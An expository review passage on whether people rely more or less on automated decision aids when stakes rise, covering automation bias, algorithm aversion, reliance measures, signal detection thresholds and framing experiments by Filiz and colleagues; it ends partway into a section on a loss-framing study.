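# Does reliance on automated decision aids change when the stakes rise? Experiments with routine, moral and military tasks

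## What is at issue, and why higher stakes could push reliance either way

An automated decision aid recommends or makes a classification, forecast or choice for the person responsible for the decision. Examples include cockpit computers that diagnose engine faults and statistical models that forecast how applicants will do at university. For decades, psychologists and engineers have studied when people follow these aids and when they overrule them. Some have studied whether people treat the same aid differently when more depends on the decision.

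Suppose people have to decide which of two kinds of shape appears in each of a set of blurred thermal images, and a classifier that is right 90% of the time suggests an answer for every image. Some of them are told that they are sorting photographs for a wildlife survey. Others see the same images and the same suggestions but are told that they are choosing targets for an air strike. Should the second group follow the classifier more closely, less closely or just as closely? Decision theory gives a fairly definite answer, but it takes experiments to find out what people actually do, and psychologists have reasons to expect a shift in either direction. Their behaviour matters wherever an organisation counts on a human reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance can erode a user's ability to control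 such a system meaningfully.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

Trust is an attitude towards an aid, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is observable behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision follows the aid. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review experiments on human decisions with AI advice and distinguish the two because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust one highly only because it agrees with them. Reliance is appropriate when people follow the aid where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. Agreement alone cannot show that reliance is appropriate, because someone who accepts every answer from a 90% accurate classifier will be right 90% of the time without distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

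Delegation means letting the system make the decision, as opposed to taking its advice. Some experiments suggest that people can respond quite differently to the two. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which participants viewed about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second. About half the slides contained a soldier in some degree of camouflage. When participants saw a computer routine's answer before giving their own, they erred on 27% of the slides that the routine got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, which the researchers interpreted as a tendency to follow the routine too much. In other experiments, participants saw the routine's answer only after giving their own, and at the end they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own answers or for the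 routine's. Of those who had learned that the routine was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", terms that engineers still use. Both failures occur outside the laboratory. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

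### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996 for the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid didn't alert them, and errors of commission, when people follow an aid's instruction without checking it or despite evidence that contradicts it.

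Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, counted both kinds of error. Eighty undergraduates monitored gauges and a map on simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid gave no alert on six of the 100 events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without an aid missed 0.18. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students obeyed it 3.92 times on average, even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Over all the events, however, the aided students gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided students, so an aid can improve performance overall and still cause errors that its user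 would not have made alone.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm that is the better guide, whether or not people know it is better. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts of students' success or on a statistical model's. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. This was a choice about delegation, because it determined whether a person or the model would make all the forecasts that counted.

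Later writers often cited this work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore correct that reading in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), pointing out that its participants chose the model more often than the human when they had seen neither perform. In Logg and colleagues' own first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. They moved 45% of the way towards that figure when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. Logg and colleagues called this preference "algorithm appreciation". Experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

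### Three meanings of "high stakes"

Stakes are the size of the gains and losses that depend on a decision, for the decider or for others. People ordinarily use "high stakes" without distinguishing between a large loss, harm to third parties and a military setting, which can vary separately. Raising the wildlife sorter's penalty from $1 to $100 per mistake increases the loss but harms nobody else. If a mistaken label sends a ranger towards a dangerous animal, the harm falls on a third party, but the setting is still civilian. A supply officer who forecasts how many blankets a barracks will need is making a military decision with little at risk. Choosing targets combines all three, so if people relied on the classifier differently there than in the wildlife survey, we could not tell from that difference alone which of the three had caused it.

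Some experiments change only a task's frame, which is how the task is described, and keep its structure, information and correct answers the same. These experiments vary the imagined stakes but not the actual payoffs. A volunteer who picks a "target" in a laboratory harms nobody, and may earn the same few dollars as one who sorts animals.

### What an ideal decision-maker would do

Suppose a right decision gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*. Following an adviser who is right with probability *p* then has an expected value of *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Making every payoff a hundred times larger multiplies every adviser's expected value by a hundred, so their ranking stays the same. A classifier that is right 90% of the time is a better guide than a person who is right 70% of the time, whether the task is to identify animals or targets. When there are only two possible outcomes, even a strong dislike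 of large losses doesn't change that ranking, because the more accurate adviser offers a better chance of the good outcome.

Checking is different, because the time and effort it takes need not grow with the stakes. Suppose that a check takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1 and always finds the error if there is one. A person who blindly follows the 90% accurate classifier expects to lose 0.1 × *L* on each image, so checking is worthwhile only when *L*, the loss from an error, is more than 10. When *L* is 5, blind reliance loses 0.5 on average, which is better than checking. When *L* is 100, it loses 10 on average, which is worse. A more reliable aid or a weaker check raises the threshold. It rises to 100 if the classifier is 99% accurate, and to 20 if the classifier is 90% accurate but the check finds only half of its errors.

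Higher stakes can thus justify less reliance when people can check the classifier's answers. With the perfect check, they follow it on 90 of 100 images instead of all 100, and overrule it only where it is wrong. If they have no way to check, higher stakes give them no reason to replace the classifier's answer with a less accurate guess of their own.

All this assumes that the losses from both kinds of error grow together, but often they do not. Suppose a wrongful strike causes a loss of *A*, a missed target causes a loss of *B*, and a shape the classifier has labelled a target has a 90% chance of being one. Striking then has an expected loss of 0.1*A*, and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.9*B*. Anyone who thinks a wrongful strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed target should hold fire. They can do so while fully accepting the classifier's estimate, so holding fire is not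 in itself a sign of aversion to the algorithm. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) state the general rule that the best policy for a classifier depends on the ratio of the two losses, each weighted by how common its class is, and stays the same as long as that ratio does.

### Reasons to expect less reliance

People who care more about the outcome may work harder at the task themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues derive this prediction from a theory of why people make less effort in groups. Someone working with an aid is like a member of a team, and puts in effort when the outcome is worth it. Severe penalties for failure make the outcome matter more, so effort should rise and reliance should fall. The researchers suggest that disuse may be a bigger problem than misuse in combat, and they cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers reported turning their automated systems off. This evidence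 is weak, because the soldiers may have had other reasons and the photograph experiments did not vary the consequences of an error. Elsewhere in the same report, however, the researchers expect larger rewards and penalties to reduce disuse, presumably because motivated people would notice which source was more accurate. The theory does not specify whether the extra effort would go into doing the task by hand or into judging the aid well.

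Fear of blame could have a similar effect. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. Someone who expects to be judged this way has a reason to ignore a good aid, and a stronger reason when a mistake would lead to an inquiry. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes operators who misjudge how good the automated and manual options are from operators who knowingly choose the option with the lower expected outcome. Fear of blame would lead operators to choose the worse option knowingly, so better information about the aid's accuracy would do little to change their choice.

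Some people may also think it wrong to let a machine settle a moral question, however accurate it is. Dietvorst and colleagues list several explanations for algorithm aversion, including a concern, described by Robyn Dawes in 1979, about the ethics of relying on algorithms for important decisions. They add that most writing on such causes rested on anecdote. The photograph experiments slightly suggest that moral scruples need not be about machines. Of the participants who explained why they had relied on themselves, 44% of those with a human partner mentioned something like a moral obligation to do so, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid. They were mostly concerned with the fairness of earning coupons by their own work, which is quite different from a decision to kill.

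### Reasons to expect more reliance

High-stakes decisions often come with time pressure and competing demands. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not remove the problem. In one experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, over-reliance appeared only among participants who had two other tasks to perform by hand. If high stakes bring stress and extra work, people may check less when checking matters most. A written scenario that mentions danger but leaves plenty of time would not reproduce this effect.

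Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people weigh their trust in the aid against their trust in themselves, so self-doubt could increase reliance. The small body of research discussed in *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* likewise suggests that the choice to turn on automation depends more on trust and self-confidence together than on accuracy or difficulty. A person who is comfortable telling deer from elk may feel unqualified to identify a combatant, and would then rely more on the classifier even if their opinion of it hadn't changed.

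People may also want someone or something else to take responsibility for the decision. Mosier and Skitka listed this diffusion of responsibility as one cause of automation bias, and in Skitka's flight simulation, students who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation, and students who had followed the aid may have come to see it that way only afterwards. The motive is close to fear of blame but has the opposite effect on reliance. Which motive is stronger may depend on whether a person expects others to condemn them for trusting the machine or for ignoring it.

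Skitka also made an early attempt to vary the risk directly, using written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed and students knew how reliable each was. In one, 70 students had to decide which of two aircraft engines to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source, whether the nearest airport was near or far. Risk did change choices when one source recommended action and the other recommended none. Students were more willing to stop a car that might be overheating if the neighbourhood was safe, and more willing to shut down a nuclear reactor if failing to do so could release radioactivity. They leaned towards the safer course whether the computer or the gauges recommended it, rather than towards or away from automation.

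Skitka calls this an action bias, because students acted even when the source recommending action was the less reliable one. Some of this bias may have been sensible. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time indicates overheating, while gauges that are right 90% of the time indicate none. If the two err independently and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, the chance that the reactor is overheating is still about 31%. Shutting it down is then the better choice if a release of radioactivity would be more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless power cut.

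## How reliance on a decision aid is measured

Researchers measure people's responses to decision aids in several ways, and the same person can seem trusting by one measure and sceptical by another. Choosing an algorithm over a human expert indicates willingness to delegate, while changing an answer after advice indicates reliance. Higher stakes could affect one but not the other, so an experiment's result depends partly on which one the experimenter measured.

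### Choosing between a human and an algorithm

In the simplest design, participants read about two decision-makers and pick one, for example a human expert who is right 60% of the time or an algorithm that is right 70% of the time. If participants know both figures and want correct decisions, those who pick the human give up accuracy, so their share measures algorithm aversion. To study the effect of stakes, the experimenter describes the task as serious to half the participants and as routine to the rest, then compares the share who pick the human in each group.

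A single choice shows little about how strong a preference is, or how the same person would treat the algorithm's advice if they kept the final say. It is also hard to interpret when the options are equally good. In one of the photograph experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students learned that the computer routine had made about as many errors as they had. Of these students, 71% justified relying on themselves by writing that the routine would not earn them more. They gave up nothing by choosing their own answers, so their choice is not evidence of aversion.

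Conjoint experiments vary several features of the options at once to estimate how much each matters. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option promised a return of 3% or 21%, and each either left the final decision to the participant or invested the money automatically. Each participant saw one of the 16 resulting scenarios, with a table comparing the two options, and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

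Preference for the algorithm averaged 3.75 overall, not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. It averaged 4.97 when the figure promised for the algorithm was 21% and 2.57 when it was 3%. Leaving the final decision to the participant had a much smaller effect, raising the average from 3.49 to 3.99. People who don't know how well the human and the algorithm perform may therefore choose the human because they expect better results, and researchers who omit this information can mistake that expectation for a dislike of machines.

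Stated choices may also differ from behaviour. Schaap and Bosse cite work by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether they used it. Schaap and Bosse therefore ran another version of their experiment in which 210 participants each had £1 of real money to invest.

### Answering, seeing advice and answering again

To measure reliance on advice more directly, experimenters ask participants to answer alone, show them the aid's answer, and let them answer again. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Because the first answer is on record, researchers can tell whether participants came to agree with the aid after seeing its answer or agreed already.

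Suppose a volunteer sorts 100 of the blurred thermal images with the 90% accurate classifier, disagrees with it at first on 33, and changes to its answer on 23 of those. The switch rate is 23% if we divide by all the images and 70% if we divide by the disagreements. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides by the disagreements, because the volunteer has no reason to switch where the two already agree.

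The switch rate can change even when people's opinion of the aid does not. A description that raises the stakes may make volunteers look harder at each image before they first answer. Suppose they are then right 90% of the time on their own, and their errors are independent of the classifier's. They will disagree with it on about 18 images in 100, and it will be right on only nine of those. The volunteer above, who was right on 73 images at first, disagreed with the classifier on 33, and it was right on 25 of those. The more careful volunteers therefore have less reason to switch, and a lower switch rate would reflect their better first answers. Some people also change their answers on a second look without any advice, and a control group that answers twice can show how often this happens.

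It also matters whether participants see the advice before they answer, since those in the photograph experiments over-relied on the routine when they saw its answer first. Operators of a real system may see its recommendation at the same time as the image, so experiments that require an unaided answer first could understate how much those operators would rely on it. But if the advice comes first, researchers have no initial answer to compare with the final one, so they need an unaided group to estimate what people would have answered alone.

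For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If someone first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120, the weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if they stay at 100 and 1 if they move to 140. The formula gives no result when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. For example, a person who moves from 139 to 142 after advice of 140 has a weight of 3. Averages can also be misleading, because the average weight is 0.5 both when everyone moves halfway to the advice and when half the people ignore it and half adopt it completely.

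The weight also doesn't show whether people moved far enough towards the advice. If the person's and the adviser's errors are independent and neither tends to estimate too high or too low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²). Here *s* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the person's errors and *a* is that of the adviser's. With *s* = 20 and *a* = 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8, so a person with a weight of 0.5 is relying too little on the adviser. The best weight would still be 0.8 if every error did a hundred times as much harm.

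### Following the aid when it is right and when it is wrong

To judge whether reliance is appropriate, we also need to know when the advice was correct. The final answers of the volunteer who sorted 100 images might look like this:

| | Followed the classifier | Overruled it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Classifier wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The volunteer followed the classifier on 90 images, as often as an ideal user would. But the classifier was wrong on six of those, and the volunteer overruled it on six others where it was right. The volunteer therefore got 88 answers correct, two fewer than by copying the classifier every time.

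The volunteer accepted wrong advice in 6% of all trials, but in 60% of the ten trials where the advice was wrong. The volunteer also rejected right advice six times, about 7% of the 90 trials where the advice was right. Someone who saw only the rates over all trials would conclude that the volunteer was equally prone to both mistakes.

In Skitka's flight simulation, students using the aid made about 6.4 errors of omission and commission in 100 events. But the aid failed on only 12 of those 100 events, so the students erred on about 53% of its failures.

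The error rate over all trials is useful for predicting how many accidents an aid will cause if it fails as often in service as in the experiment. The error rate over only the trials with wrong advice shows whether people catch the aid's failures. Error rates from different experiments, such as those in which West Point cadets identified aircraft, can be compared only if they use the same denominator. The wrong-advice rate usually rests on few observations, however. If a volunteer receives ten wrong suggestions, each one they follow raises their rate by ten percentage points. Adding more wrong suggestions makes the aid less accurate, which may itself change how people use it.

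The table still doesn't show what the volunteer would have answered without advice. Suppose the volunteer's first answer was already wrong on two of the ten images that the classifier got wrong, so the advice did not cause those errors. The volunteer was right at first on the other eight, then switched to the wrong answer on four and kept the right answer on four. The volunteer was wrong at first on 25 of the 90 images that the classifier got right, and corrected 19 of those answers after seeing the advice.

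Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, introduced by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that use only these informative cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of initial errors that people correct when the advice is right, here 19 of 25, or 76%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct initial answers that people keep when the advice is wrong, here 4 of 8, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula for over-reliance that divides the changes from right to wrong by all the initial disagreements, which gives 4 of 33, or 12%. This volunteer's rate of over-reliance on the classifier is therefore 6%, 12%, 50% or 60%, depending on the formula. The 22 experiments in the review used no common measure, so percentages from different studies are often not comparable.

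All these calculations require a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, points out that personal and moral questions may not have one. Researchers can still count how often people change a moral judgement after advice, but they must decide which judgement is right before they can classify the changes as over-reliance or appropriate reliance.

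### Time with the automation switched on, and questionnaires

Flying an aircraft or running a plant involves continuous control, with few separate answers to count, so researchers can instead record how long people leave the automation on. They often ask about trust as well, either before the task to measure people's general tendency to trust technology, or afterwards to measure their trust in the particular system.

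In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) used both methods with 17 US Army aviators. In each of four trials lasting about five minutes, the aviators handled four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They could turn on automation for any task at any time, and the computer also prompted them to do so when their performance fell below a set level. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

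The researchers measured reliance by how long the automation was on. They called it "delegation" when an aviator turned the automation on without a prompt and "compliance" when the aviator did so after a prompt. The aviators also filled in a six-item questionnaire about technology at the start and a 12-item questionnaire about trust in the automation after each trial.

Aviators who were generally more inclined to trust technology reported more trust in the automation, but neither questionnaire predicted reliance, delegation or compliance. Task and workload mattered more. The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were more likely to comply with a prompt when their workload was high, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they complied and 15.9 when they did not. If a high-stakes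 task is also a busier one, people might accept more help from a machine without trusting it more.

With only 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and behaviour. The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, perhaps because it was reliable enough to be worth using at either level, as Ranes and colleagues suggest. The experiment is stronger evidence that questionnaires cannot replace observing behaviour than that trust has no effect on behaviour.

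Time with the automation on is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because people may leave a setting alone. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between manual and automatic control, and one subsystem failed periodically. Participants rarely changed their settings within a session, even after a failure. Two hours of automatic control may therefore reflect one decision at the start rather than continued confidence in the machine.

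### Using an aid as an adviser or as a trigger

Two people can give the same answer after advice but reach it differently. One may examine the display and also consider the aid's suggestion, while the other responds largely to the suggestion. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, tried to separate these processes in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants had to detect conflicts between aircraft, either manually or with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time.

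Participants were more accurate with the aid than without it when its advice was right, and less accurate when its advice was wrong. They took longer to reject wrong advice than to make matching decisions without an aid. The researchers fitted these choices and response times to an evidence accumulation model. In such models, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and a person responds when the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. An aid acts as a trigger if its suggestion directly adds to the evidence for an answer, and as an adviser if it only influences how the person processes the information on the display.

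According to the model, participants mainly treated the 75% aid as an adviser, whereas the 95% aid directly added to the evidence for the answer it recommended. This direct effect was stronger in people who reported more trust. The result differs from the one with the aviators, but the air traffic participants responded to a suggestion on each decision, while the aviators chose when to turn automation on as they handled three other tasks.

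The distinction between adviser and trigger comes from a fitted model, so it depends on the model's assumptions about how people reach decisions. Response times are still worth recording in experiments on stakes, because people who are told the stakes are high might check each suggestion more carefully and then accept it anyway. They would take longer to respond, but their switch rate would stay the same.

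### Unequal costs and the threshold for answering "threat"

People may also change their answers because one kind of mistake has become worse than the other. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains how signal detection theory separates this effect from people's ability to tell things apart. A person who must classify an ambiguous image as a threat or harmless can detect a threat (a hit), overlook it (a miss), call a harmless image a threat (a false alarm) or correctly call it harmless.

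Suppose that each image gives the person an impression of danger, which we can represent as a number. For harmless images the numbers vary around 0, and for threats they vary around a higher value, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Both sets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a larger *d*′ means that the person can tell threats from harmless images more easily. The person answers "threat" when the number is above some threshold. The threshold that minimises the expected loss is

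*x*\* = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) × ln[(*P*(harmless) / *P*(threat)) × (*C*(false alarm) / *C*(miss))]

where *P* is the probability of each kind of image, *C* is the loss from each kind of error compared with a correct answer, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose *d*′ is 2 and threats and harmless images are equally common. If both errors are equally bad, the logarithm is 0 and the best threshold is 1. The person then detects 84% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 16% of the harmless images. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best threshold rises to 1 + (ln 4)/2, or about 1.69. The person then detects only 62% of the threats and raises a false alarm on about 5% of the harmless images, although their eyesight and skill have not changed. If misses were the worse error, the best threshold would fall below 1.

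Researchers can check that ability has stayed the same by estimating *d*′ from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. They convert each rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then subtract the false alarm value from the hit value. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* also describes this calculation. Both pairs of rates above give a *d*′ of 2.

Suppose this person now has the 90% accurate classifier, and its errors are independent of theirs. A "threat" label lowers the chance that the image is harmless from one in two to one in ten, so the person needs less evidence of their own to answer "threat". After a "harmless" label, they need more. If both errors are equally bad, the best thresholds are −0.10 after a "threat" label and 2.10 after a "harmless" label, and the person agrees with each label about 94% of the time. If a false alarm is four times as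 bad as a miss, the thresholds rise to 0.59 and 2.79. Agreement with "threat" labels then falls to 86%, and agreement with "harmless" labels rises to 98%.

An experimenter who counted only agreement with the "threat" labels would find less reliance when the stakes were higher and might attribute it to distrust, even though the person's confidence in the classifier had not changed. A real loss of confidence would reduce agreement with both labels. Experiments that describe a task as military therefore need to report agreement with each label separately, since participants may well think that killing a civilian is worse than missing a target.

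### What a clean test of framing needs

To test whether describing a task as grave changes reliance, experimenters need to keep everything else the same. Both groups should see identical images in the same order, with the same suggestions and the same errors. Raees and Papangelis contrast checking that an email to one's boss is professional with judging the sentiment of a tweet, and suggest that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more. But these tasks also differ in difficulty and familiarity, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of stakes. Participants should also have the same information about how serious each kind of error is. Dzindolet and colleagues told their participants that missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious.

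Participants need to know how accurate the aid is, and its accuracy must be the same in both groups. Otherwise they may assume that the armed forces have better or worse software than a wildlife charity. People already have strong expectations about how accurate computers are. When Dzindolet and colleagues told some students that a computer routine would help them with 200 slides, the students predicted that it would make about 14 errors. Students who expected help from a previous participant predicted about 46. After the task, experimenters can ask both groups to estimate the aid's accuracy, to check whether people accepted the stated figure for one task but not the other.

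Studies also need a comparison with human advice, because a serious task may make people less willing to take advice from anyone. Suppose the grave description lowers the switch rate from 40% to 30% when the advice comes from a classifier. If the rate falls by the same amount when identical advice comes from a person, participants have become more cautious about advice in general. If it stays at 40% for human advice, the change is specific to the classifier. The human adviser and the classifier need the same stated accuracy, because different expectations of error, such as the students' predictions of 14 and 46 errors, would otherwise distort the comparison.

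Experimenters also have to check that participants noticed the description and took it seriously. Schaap and Bosse asked their participants what profit the algorithm offered and whether the human expert left them in control, and at least 95% answered each question correctly. These questions test whether people read the scenario, but someone can remember that a task was about air strikes and still treat it as a puzzle. Asking how serious a mistake felt would help detect this. Excluding people who fail such checks can bias the results if more people fail after reading one description than the other. Schaap and Bosse replaced 13 participants who failed, then repeated the analysis with them included and found essentially the same results.

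Real consequences are the hardest requirement to meet. Twenty of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI system. Dzindolet and colleagues called for experiments with varied consequences as early as 2001. Experimenters cannot ethically cause real casualties, but they can pay for correct answers, deduct money for errors or let mistakes reduce a donation to charity. If they use both small and large payments with each description, they can measure the effect of the money separately from the effect of the description.

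## The same business decision with minor or severe consequences

Economists at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Wolfsburg, Germany, tested whether people turn down a better algorithm more often when failure would be serious. They told participants how often a human expert and an algorithm succeed, then asked them to choose between the two. They first used six tasks, but critics objected that the tasks differed in more than how serious failure would be. In a follow-up, they used a single task and changed only the description of its consequences.

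### Six tasks, from weather forecasts to brain scans

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) report a November 2020 experiment with 143 students. Each student imagined managing an organisation that was about to offer a new service, and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide all of it. The algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. Each drew one of ten cards to determine the outcome. Seven cards won if the student had chosen the algorithm, and six if the student had chosen the experts. Choosing the experts therefore cost a student 40 cents on average.

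Each student saw only one of the six services. Before choosing, they rated how serious the decision was for the customers, from 0 to 10.

| Task | Average gravity rating | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.42 | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Suggesting dating partners | 6.33 | 6 of 24 (25%) |
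| Selecting recipes | 7.87 | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 6 of 25 (24%) |

In the first three tasks, which the researchers classed as serious, 35 of 71 students (49%) chose the human experts. In the other three, 21 of 72 (29%) did. If the two groups of tasks had the same effect on students' choices, a gap at least this large would appear about 1.4% of the time (*p* = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to think harder about serious decisions and so pay more attention to the success rates. They called the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people avoided the algorithm more often when a mistake would do more damage.

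The serious and mild tasks differed in more than the gravity of their consequences, although Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, the first version of the work, that this was the only difference. Their instructions defined success differently for each task. The transport company succeeded if all of its 100,000 passengers arrived safely, the law firm if its clients' penalties were below the national average, and the dating site if its app store rating improved. The tasks also differed in how familiar they were, how common automation already was, and whether they raised moral questions.

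The instructions also stated how often each option would fail but not how badly. A student might imagine that a fault in a driverless fleet would cause many crashes at once, while a human driver's mistake would cause one. The drivers fail 40% of the time and the driverless vehicles 30%, so choosing the drivers minimises expected harm if a failure of the driverless fleet is more than a third worse than a failure by the drivers. A student who chose the drivers for this reason would lose 40 cents on average and count as averse to algorithms, despite acting on a sensible concern for passengers.

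Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by splitting the six tasks into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. The split by gravity gave the clearest difference. The split by how widely people already use algorithms for the task came next (*p* = 0.056), while splits by familiarity and by the need for human skills such as empathy showed almost no difference. This method can't separate gravity from any other feature that the three serious tasks share and the three mild ones lack. For example, someone who thinks a machine should never decide about a person's life or freedom would object to the same three tasks.

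They also found that the probability of choosing the algorithm fell by 3.9 percentage points for each extra point on the gravity scale. But students who distrust driverless vehicles may rate the decision to use them as more serious because of that distrust, so the ratings do not establish that higher stakes reduce reliance on the algorithm either.

### One decision and one changed paragraph

Critics at two conferences in 2021 and a reviewer for the journal raised the objection. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024), in *When it really matters*, call it "certainly justified" and describe a new experiment to address it. Between 24 April and 8 May 2024, 150 students in the same laboratory imagined helping to manage a large company that faced a complex decision, partly subject to chance, and lacked the expertise to make it. They could base the decision on advice from an experienced management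 consultant, who handled 60 in 100 such decisions successfully, or from a specialised computer program, which handled 70 in 100.

Half the students read that the decision was of no great importance, and that the company's turnover and profit would improve or deteriorate "minimally". The other half read that it was very serious. Success would improve turnover and profit significantly, while failure would damage them dramatically and even threaten the company's existence. The other instructions were identical. Every student earned €1 if the decision succeeded and nothing if it failed, so choosing the program would earn 70 cents on average and choosing the consultant 60. Control questions covered the program's success rate, the payment and the consequences for the company.

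When little was at stake, 13 of 75 students (17.3%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (30.7%) when the company's survival was at stake. Filiz and colleagues describe this difference as significant at the 10% level (*p* = 0.056), though it narrowly misses the conventional 5% level. The difference was larger among the 99 business students, of whom 6 of 52 (11.5%) chose the consultant after reading the mild version and 17 of 47 (36.2%) after reading the severe one (*p* = 0.008).

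This is a much better test of stakes than the comparison of six tasks, because the students had no reason to think about driverless cars or the rights of defendants, and a failure had the same stated consequences whoever gave the advice. The program was the better choice in both versions, whether a student wanted the company to survive or wanted the euro.

### How precise the result is

The difference between the two groups is 13.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, of about 0 to 27. The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no effect to one twice as large as the students showed. Filiz and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect this time, and a test for that direction alone would halve the *p*-value from 0.056 to 0.028, but a common correction for small samples would raise it to 0.085. They seem to have applied this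 correction to only one of their two published *p*-values, since the counts reproduce 0.056 without it and 0.008 with it.

If the true shares equal the observed ones, another experiment with 75 students in each group would produce a *p*-value below 0.05 only about half the time. A failed replication of that size would therefore be weak evidence against the effect. Researchers would need about 160 students in each group to raise the chance to 80%.

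The result for business students is weaker evidence than it looks. Filiz and colleagues' one stated hypothesis was about the whole sample, not particular faculties. They suggest that business students reacted more strongly because the scenario was more familiar to them. The 51 students from other faculties showed the opposite pattern. Subtracting the business students' figures from the totals shows that 7 of 23 (30%) chose the consultant when little was at stake and 6 of 28 (21%) when much was.

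A simple test of whether the two sets of students responded differently gives a *p*-value of about 0.02, so familiarity may matter. But researchers can also divide a sample by sex, age or year of study, and some division will often produce a striking contrast by chance. If the contrast between faculties is real, the experiment offers no evidence that severe consequences make people in general more likely to turn to the human expert. If it arose by chance, 13 points is a better estimate for business students too than the 25 points they showed.

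Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) published the experiment in *Economics and Business Letters* as *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*. The article reports the same 150 students and results, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

### A threatened loss and other comparisons

The same laboratory ran a related experiment with 200 students in the same two weeks of 2024. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) tested whether fear of losing money would make people more willing to use a superior algorithm. People usually feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so the researchers expected a threatened loss to push students towards the safer option.

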